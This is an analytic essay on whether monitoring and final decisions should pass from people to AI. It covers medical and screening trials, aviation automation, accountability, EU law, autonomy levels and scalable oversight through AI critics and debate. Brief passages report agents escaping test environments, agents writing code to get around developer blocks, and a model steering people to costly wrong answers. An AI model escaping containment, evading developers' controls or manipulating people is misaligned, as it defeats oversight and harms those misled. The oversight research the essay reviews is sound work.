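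Doctors without AI scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%, but this came from only 30 answers, and its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives little evidence that doctors make a good AI's results worse, and it doesn't show that they improve them.

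When doctors in the experiment entered their own answers first, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of theirs in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse the case independently, but the doctors' answers influenced it anyway. This should worry anybody designing a human check, because a second opinion that copies the first is a poor check on it, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

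Other studies have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 trial on treatment decisions in which doctors scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though it calls the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

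### Breast screening

Screening offers better evidence because researchers can follow real patients and find out which cancers it missed. The largest trial took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two.

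Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women either way. Cancers that emerged between screenings, which include those that screening missed, came to 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading by 44.2%.

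The gain in detection may overstate the benefit to patients. In the same review, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without (6.4 against 5.0), but the number emerging between screenings fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

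Supporters of handing over often cite this trial, which is good evidence that AI can replace many second readings, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. A Spanish trial went further and tested a system in which AI cleared low-risk scans on its own. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose scans went through this system and ordinary double reading in parallel, so the radiologists' readings could be used to check the scans that the AI had cleared. The AI system cut reading by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women.

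Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a woman unnecessarily. On standard digital mammograms, the Spanish system found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about 13 more women, or roughly eight extra recalls per extra cancer. Most people would probably accept that, but a programme with too few clinics to see the recalled women might not.

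The closest test of AI reading alone is a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. The review reports that AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from 7% fewer to 4% more. Radiologists still discussed the flagged scans before recalling anyone, so the study supports letting AI do the first reading but doesn't settle whether it should make the final decision on a recall.

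### When a person still adds something

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why adding a person can help at one stage of AI progress and hurt at another. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as the severity of a disease, from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has.

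A person who combined the two estimates perfectly would always do at least as well as the AI alone, because anything the person knew that the AI didn't would improve the answer. The researchers assume, more realistically, that the person counts shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor reads a worrying blood test, the AI raises an alarm because of the same test, and the doctor treats the alarm as a second piece of evidence.

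Precision in the model measures how much information an estimate carries, so higher is better. Write P for the precision of what everybody knew beforehand, H for that of the person's evidence and A for that of the AI's. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (P + H)
- AI alone: 1 / (P + A)
- person with AI: 1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A

The second term in the last formula is the penalty for shared clues. If there were none, the term would be zero and the pair would do better than either partner alone. In the table, P and H are both 1 and the person shares a quarter of the AI's clues.

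| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The pair has the smallest error when the AI's evidence is as good as the person's or twice as good, but the AI does better alone once its evidence is more than about 2.6 times as good.

The more the person's clues overlap with the AI's, the sooner the AI should take over alone. If the person shares two-thirds of the AI's clues, a weak AI makes the person worse, and the pair is best only while the AI's precision is between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's. Above an overlap of 75%, the pair is never best, and the job should pass straight from the person to the AI once the AI is better. Two readers of the same X-ray probably overlap a great deal, but a doctor who has examined the patient overlaps much less with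 an AI that has read only the notes.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually do best if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But their own assumptions allow an exception, because the AI's precision is limited by the clues it has access to. In the example in the table, if the AI has no access to half of what the person knows, such as how a patient looks and moves, and the overlap is still a quarter, its precision can't rise above 2. That is below the switching point, so the person and the AI together remain the best option. A hospital could raise the limit by giving the AI cameras and sensors, so the exception may not last.

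The model also shows that independent evidence can be valuable. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. For rare conditions, a second judge with separate evidence may be worth keeping even if the AI is better overall.

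### Machines that already overrule pilots

Aviation gave machines authority over people in two narrow situations well before modern AI. The first case followed a collision between a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. Both planes had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft. The two planes' units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

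An air traffic controller, working alone while some of his equipment was down for maintenance, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, but they followed the controller. The cargo crew also descended, following a command from their own TCAS, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

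The rules at the time left some doubt about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization then stated explicitly that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller might know things that TCAS does not, but may be working from older information. A crew that disobeys TCAS also undermines the other crew's avoidance maneuver, so an override rate that would be harmless in a clinic could be fatal here.

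In the second precedent, the machine flies the manoeuvre without the pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

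Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The order matters because pilots would have switched off a system that kept taking control during deliberate low flying. In the terms of the override formula, the machine reviews the pilot. The designers kept f close to zero by having the machine wait until almost any competent pilot would already have pulled up.

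These cases show that a person doesn't always need to make the final decision where lives are at stake, but they don't show much more. Each machine controls one manoeuvre for a few seconds, against a danger that engineers can define exactly, and people still fly the rest of the flight. Diagnosis has no equivalent of an imminent crash into the ground. The precedents are a better model for giving an AI authority over one well-tested step than for handing it a whole job, much as robotaxis were given authority on particular roads after testing.

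### Deferring to a more reliable judge

This view rests on what *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls "AI preemptionism", the belief that once an AI is known to be reliably better than you on some subject, its verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The idea goes back to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who wrote about human authorities. They argued that if somebody has a better record than you, mixing your judgement into theirs moves you away from the more accurate answer.

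Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, you are right 80% of the time, and your errors are independent. In 100 questions you will disagree on about 23, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If you go with your own answer in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen by a feeling that is no better than chance, you will be right about 92% of the time, compared with 95% if you always accept the AI's answer. You could beat the AI only by picking out the four disagreements in which it is wrong, and feeling sure is poor evidence that you have found one.

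Lange still rejects preemptionism. An AI's advice may not account for everything the user knows, and its good record can make users assume that it does. The AI may also not give reasons the user can understand, so a doctor who drops their own reasoning has nothing to put in its place. He also worries that people surrounded by AI advice could lose the means to notice when it is wrong, since it comes without the hesitation or visible doubt a human expert might show.

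He proposes instead that users treat the AI's verdict as strong evidence and normally follow it. The exceptions are cases where the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself, the AI has shown bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable expert disagrees, or the user has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider.

This concedes a lot to the other side, because in ordinary cases with none of these warning signs, Lange's user and the preemptionist do the same thing. They disagree mostly about the last exception. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s: a formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you should ignore it if you know he has just broken his leg. But people can come to see such exceptions in too many cases. An organisation could settle the matter by recording the reason for every override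 and checking later who was right. Overrides for "new information" should stay if they turn out right more often than not; otherwise, the exception is causing deaths.

People can also believe an AI without giving it authority. A doctor may accept an AI's estimate that a treatment has a 30% chance of success and still let the patient decide whether that chance is worth the side effects. Better accuracy doesn't determine how to weigh one person's aims against another's.

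### Tests, older systems and better teamwork

The most serious objection to the medical evidence is probably that test cases differ from real ones. The written cases in the trial by Everett and colleagues already included the patient's history, examination findings and test results. Doctors spend much of their working day gathering that information, and the researchers acknowledge that the trial did not test this part of the job. Written cases may also favour language models, which learn from large amounts of similar text.

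Better answers may not lead to better health. In a trial of more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change how patients fared in the short term, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician decides, so this is weak evidence against the tool. But it does mean that a higher score on written cases can't be converted directly into lives saved. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji also urges caution about the JAMA essay, based on medicine's long experience of quality improvement.

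Defenders of the handover can fairly demand that the human check be tested in the same way. Hospitals rarely know how often their reviewers overturn a correct answer. If nobody has measured c and f, keeping the reviewer is also a bet on untested performance. This argument is weaker for rare disasters, because an AI's record may be too short to show how often it fails.

Many of the experiments are also old. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the studies Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used simple classifiers that predate today's leading language models. Even the doctors in the 2026 trial used GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25. Newer systems are more accurate, so adding a person should make results worse in more jobs. But they can also discuss a case and answer questions, which the old classifiers couldn't, and this might help people judge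 when to trust them. The experiments so far don't establish which effect is larger.

Better-designed teamwork is the strongest hope for keeping people useful. The 2024 trial and the one by Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and doctors without AI scored nearly the same in both. A general chatbot raised doctors' scores by about two points, and the redesigned system by seven to ten. Some of the improvement may come from experience with generative AI, which 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used, compared with about 8% in the later one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which the format of the AI's advice also strongly affected how much it helped. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear gain.

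But these designs mostly bring doctors up to the AI's level. To get beyond it, people probably need to do different work from the AI. Thomas Malone, one of Vaccaro's co-authors, argues in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that each should take the parts of a job they do better. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, but the result is too uncertain to rely on.

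The override formula suggests why dividing the work between the AI and a reviewer could succeed. The AI in the earlier example, which errs 1% of the time, makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who checks every case raises that to about 248. If the AI instead marks 500 cases as doubtful, including 60 of its errors, and the same reviewer checks only those, they correct 30 errors and add about nine. The total falls to about 79, which is better than the AI alone, and the reviewer checks only a twentieth of the cases.

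This depends on the AI marking the right cases as doubtful. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. If the cases marked as doubtful contained only five of the 100 errors, the reviewer would correct two or three of them but make about ten correct answers wrong, and the AI would again do better alone. A clinic can check this by comparing the AI's error rate on the cases it marks as doubtful with its error rate on the rest.

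## The case for keeping the final decision with people

The case for handing monitoring to AI rests on measured accuracy. Many people who want a human to keep the final decision accept those measurements but deny that they settle the question. They give four reasons: somebody must be answerable when things go wrong, the people affected have a claim to a human decision, people make different mistakes from machines, and people may not be able to take back authority once they have given it up.

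### Someone must be answerable

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns can do harm that its makers couldn't foresee and its operator couldn't prevent, so blaming either seems unfair, and blaming the machine achieves nothing. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations later used the phrase "meaningful human control" for what should fill the gap, but they had not agreed on what it meant.

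*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Under tracking, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that kept firing after a school bus drove into view would fail this condition, because its commander would have had a reason to stop. Under tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

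Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A radiologist who signs every report without knowing how the software fails lacks the understanding that tracing requires. A robotaxi with no driver might meet both conditions if it responds to what its designers care about and someone at the company understands where it goes wrong. So this account better supports having a competent person answer for the system than having that person make every final decision.

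Courts can also deal with some harm without finding a guilty person. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for a defective product regardless of who was at fault, which may serve a patient's family better than a long search for someone to blame. But a payment doesn't explain what happened, and it is no substitute for punishing a war crime. Having an answerable person therefore matters most where people would want a public explanation or a punishment, and less where compensation would be enough.

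### A claim to a human decision

An asylum seeker can put their case to an official and, if refused, complain about the official to a court. Supporters of a right to a human decision value that exchange separately from the accuracy of the result. They think a government owes the people it coerces an answer from someone who understands what coercion means and belongs to a chain of officials that voters can remove. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, applied this to weapons, arguing that a machine can't appreciate the value of a life and so shouldn't decide to end one.

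In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one, since human officials are also biased and inconsistent, and their reasoning is hard to examine.

The case for keeping the final decision with people depends heavily on the question being decided. Whether a scan shows a tumour has the same answer whoever reads it, so most patients would presumably choose the more accurate reader. But whether a burglar with two small children should go to prison depends partly on how much mercy a society wants to show, and a record of past accuracy can't settle that. Some people would still prefer the machine, perhaps because they expect the official to be prejudiced, which is a reason to let people insist on a human decision without forcing one on everybody. A human decision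 requires the official to judge the case, not just read out the software's score.

### A second judge with different errors

In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared the report with other warning systems and found that it was false. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) recounts the incident as a lesson about ceding control to machines. The incident is at least as much a lesson about independent evidence, because the staff had other sensors to consult.

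In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot system in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their battery lacked its full communications equipment. They fired and killed both airmen. The human decision added no safety in this case because the crew was relying mostly on the system's incorrect classification.

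Where a person does have separate evidence, even a poor reviewer can be worthwhile if the action is irreversible. Suppose an AI agent asks permission to make permanent changes to a company's records, and one request in 1,000 would be a disaster. An engineer stops 30% of the disasters but also blocks 10% of the harmless requests. By the weighted form of the override formula, the review is worthwhile if a disaster is more than about 333 times as bad as a needless refusal. Losing the customer database is probably that bad. But if the company keeps backups and can undo any change within an hour, a bad request probably does too little damage to justify the review, and the engineer does more harm than good.

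This argument supports a human veto over irreversible actions when it is safe to wait. It gives little support for letting a person order something the machine advises against. It also fails where delay is dangerous, which is why pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system instead of stopping to think.

### Authority that people can use later

The last argument is that keeping the final decision with people lets them change course later. A hospital board that can switch off a diagnostic system can still do so next year, when it knows more, but it loses that option if it closes its radiology department.

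Whether an organisation should delay handing monitoring to an AI can depend on whether it could reverse the decision, even if the chance that the AI is flawed stays the same. Suppose a handover would bring benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 5% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that would eventually cause a loss of 1,000. Two more years of testing would reveal the flaw. Waiting forgoes benefits of 20, while a permanent handover today carries an expected loss of 50, so it is better to wait. If the organisation could instead take the job back after losing only 100, the expected loss would fall to 5, and it should hand over at once.

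The argument supports waiting only as long as people learn something from it. The forgone 20 may also be patients who would have lived. The power to take the job back is of little use if nobody can still do the job, or if the institution no longer depends on people and has stopped listening to them.

Still, I think this is the strongest of the four arguments when the AI is very capable, because it applies even if the AI has better judgment than people. It requires only that people might one day discover a mistake or change their minds about what they want.

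### Against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and her colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face generalize the concern about control by sorting agents into five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it picks tools; at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. In the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code may create a way around that block.

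Mitchell and colleagues compare claimed benefits and harms across 14 values. They judge that more autonomy increases the risks to safety, security and privacy, and increases both benefits and risks for other values, such as efficiency. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify its foreseeable harms, and recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They want the same rule to apply to AGI, if anyone builds it.

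Their rule has become harder to apply since February 2025. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top level in the paper's table. But the paper's text reserves "fully autonomous" for agents that can do this beyond predefined constraints. By that definition, an agent in a secure test environment is acceptable as long as the environment contains it, and OpenAI's agents have escaped from their test environments.

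The analysis also doesn't compare the risks a machine adds when people give up control with the human risks it removes. Supporters of handing over control would insist on that comparison, and Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that a robotaxi does one job and can't rewrite its own limits. Their case is much stronger against general agents with broad access than against autonomy as such.

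### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect people to stay in control, but mainly because they think AI without human control will be slow to arrive and bad for business. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades.

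Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Similarly, a more capable AI doesn't automatically gain power over a hospital or a bank, because people still decide what to connect it to. Those who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they focus on giving it good aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power.

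The second step in their argument is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In medicine, new tools are also hard to test. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

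As machines take over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and handling failures. They don't want a person to approve everything, because they think that leads either to rubber-stamping or to losing to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, limited permissions, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse.

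### How that forecast has fared

The forecast of slow adoption has held up well in medicine and aviation, where regulators have let AI take over one narrow task at a time. It has been less accurate inside AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude came to lead about a quarter of research and development work within six months, and the company didn't need a regulator's approval or have to persuade a cautious customer. The essay's safety-related "speed limits" depend on somebody being able to enforce them.

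The authors also made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute found in October 2025 that its best human forecasters still beat the best models, but that models were on course to catch up around the end of 2026. Catching up would not be enough to refute the forecasting prediction, but models would refute it if they kept improving at the same rate afterwards.

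Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion appeared within weeks. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while either a person or an older Claude model tried to persuade them. The model was better than paid human persuaders at steering participants to wrong answers, which cost the participants money. Narayanan and Kapoor have some grounds to object, since the stakes were small and the human persuaders weren't professionals. But the result still weakens their argument that limits on persuasion would make controlling AI manageable.

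They expected poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, and the evidence for this is mixed. They cite the robotaxi company Cruise, which fell behind Waymo after losing its licence. A crash is visible and quickly hurts the company responsible, but a subtle flaw in an AI model may appear much later and harm people outside the company. People at the leading AI companies already review only a tiny share of what their agents do.

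In his July conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintained that the framework is correct unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He addressed Anthropic's figures in September. He argued that people can hand over every task they know how to specify and still be needed for the work between tasks, and that this human bottleneck is essential to keeping control. He said fully closed-loop self-improvement could break the balance, and that it is a better target for regulation than computing power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading agents wrote in their tests. They also criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, so they do not defend human decisions everywhere.

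One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the early effects may be gradual but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems logically right, because slow adoption so far is evidence about hospitals and regulators, and little evidence about what happens if AI research stops needing people. Narayanan concedes much of this in his own exception, so the two sides mainly disagree about how likely that exception is.

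### What the law requires

European law on human oversight is less strict than its reputation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary training and authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses that include marking exams, sorting job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery.

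Article 14 does not generally reserve the final decision for a person. Its closest rule covers software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a person the most harm, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

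Article 14 was not yet binding on high-risk systems in December 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the delay only provided more time and left an overly demanding law in place.

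Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents, or another law authorises it. Even when a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

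EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and companies might have avoided the rule by adding a clerk. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court in effect recognised decision handover, in which a person formally approves a decision that a machine has made.

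The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets, so the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

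Governments have been firmest about keeping human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision itself. The 2022 commitment is much broader because it also covers the actions that inform the decision. Under the 2024 statement, a president who acts on an AI's false warning has still made the decision. Russia joined neither statement, and neither includes any means of checking compliance.

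### Autonomy in stages

Laws of this kind don't settle how often an agent should stop and ask. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries signed, gives a partial answer in its companion report on agents. The report says people can't approve every action in a long chain, so organisations should require human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. It adds that they can relax the approvals and give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable.

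Utah's prescription pilot already works roughly like this. The approach fits the argument from irreversible harm well, and it spares reviewers many trivial requests. But a good record on small tasks is weak evidence about large ones. The companion report also does not address agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, and such an agent might pass every stage. Relaxing approvals step by step also does not determine where to stop, so anyone who wants people to keep certain decisions permanently has to name them in advance, as governments have tried to do for nuclear weapons.

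### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

The main objection to requiring a person to make the final decision is that the person often can't do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Worse, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the human check as a safeguard.

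The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described that human as a "moral crumple zone" after an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that its software had failed to recognise her correctly and that the company's safety culture was inadequate. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

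The argument that people should keep the final decision so that someone is answerable can be used against its supporters. If an organisation keeps a person mainly to take the blame, that person is a scapegoat, and the people who could have prevented the accident have less reason to try. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, see the same danger for people who use AI agents. They quote OpenAI's assurance to users that "you're always in control", but argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

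Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose giving overseers knowledge of the system, a view of its actions, real control over it and enough time to intervene. They also want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility with overseers, and people investigating a failure to have access to the records. They want developers to add deliberate pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate reviewers, because long use of AI may erode the abilities that oversight needs.

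These are sensible measures, but they take time, which most organisations hoped to save. It will also be hard to tell who has taken them seriously. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clear standards for when oversight under Article 14 is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

Green would put the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the plan would then need public review and approval. If the agency's reviewers couldn't catch the algorithm's errors, it would have to find another safeguard or stop using the algorithm. A supporter of handing decisions to AI would instead advise the agency to remove the reviewers. That may be the better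 advice for an AI that reads medical scans and has a long record of accuracy, but removing the reviewers from a system that recommends prison sentences would leave defendants with nobody to answer them.

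## The case for supervising AI with the help of other AI

Supporters of scalable oversight agree with Ben Green that unaided reviewers often can't catch an AI's errors, but they would keep the reviewers and give them better tools. Other AI systems would do most of the checking and present their findings in a form that a person can judge. The person would keep the authority to accept the work, reject it or stop the system. AI companies already leave most routine safety checking to AI, so it matters a great deal whether people can still judge the work well when they see it mainly through other AI systems.

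The case rests on the idea that judging work can be easier than doing it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Where checking is this much easier, a person can supervise an AI far more capable than themselves. But finding a subtle flaw in a tax plan may take as much expertise as writing the plan. Scalable oversight methods are attempts to make work like this easier to check.

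### A second AI that looks for mistakes

In the simplest method, one AI does the work, another looks for flaws in it, and a person checks whether those flaws are real. Suppose an AI summarises a 300-page safety report on a drug and leaves out a warning about liver damage. A critic AI compares the summary with the report and points to the warning on page 212. The person reads that page and sends the summary back. If the critic invented the warning, the person finds that out just as quickly. But the person will probably miss any flaw that the critic doesn't mention.

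Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for code in 2024. The AI critics sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so it was unclear which effect would be larger as models improved.

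Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's answers. The strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points, compared with a judge that was given only the first model's defence of its own answer. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

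The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings that failed, the judges did much less checking of their own when they had a critic, which looks a lot like automation bias in people. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, and each extra round takes more of the judge's time.

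### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more elaborate method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AIs take turns defending opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Developers train the AIs to win these debates. The hope is that lying is harder than arguing for the truth, because a liar has to defend every false step while the opponent needs to expose only one.

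For example, a landlord might ask whether a 90-page lease lets a tenant sublet a shop. One AI says yes and quotes clause 14. A second AI replies that clause 31 withdraws this permission for ground-floor shops. The landlord can settle the question by reading those two clauses, unless the first AI cites a third.

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but when everyone had the same information, it did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without a debate. So some of the early success probably came from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a judge can follow a dispute between two systems that reason better than the judge.

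Human judges are also prone to automation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and access to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these made people more accurate when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

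Somebody who always agreed with that model would score 75%, so an oversight method is useful only if it beats that score. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, they found signs that people may have done well partly by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works less well as models come to know everything their users know.

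The best recent evidence that debate helps human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The study used ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge picked between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve. Weighted votes among several human judges were more accurate than individual judgments, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

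After the debate, individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so much of the gain came from correcting that belief. The improvement is real, but the procedure is too unreliable for a decision like approving a medicine.

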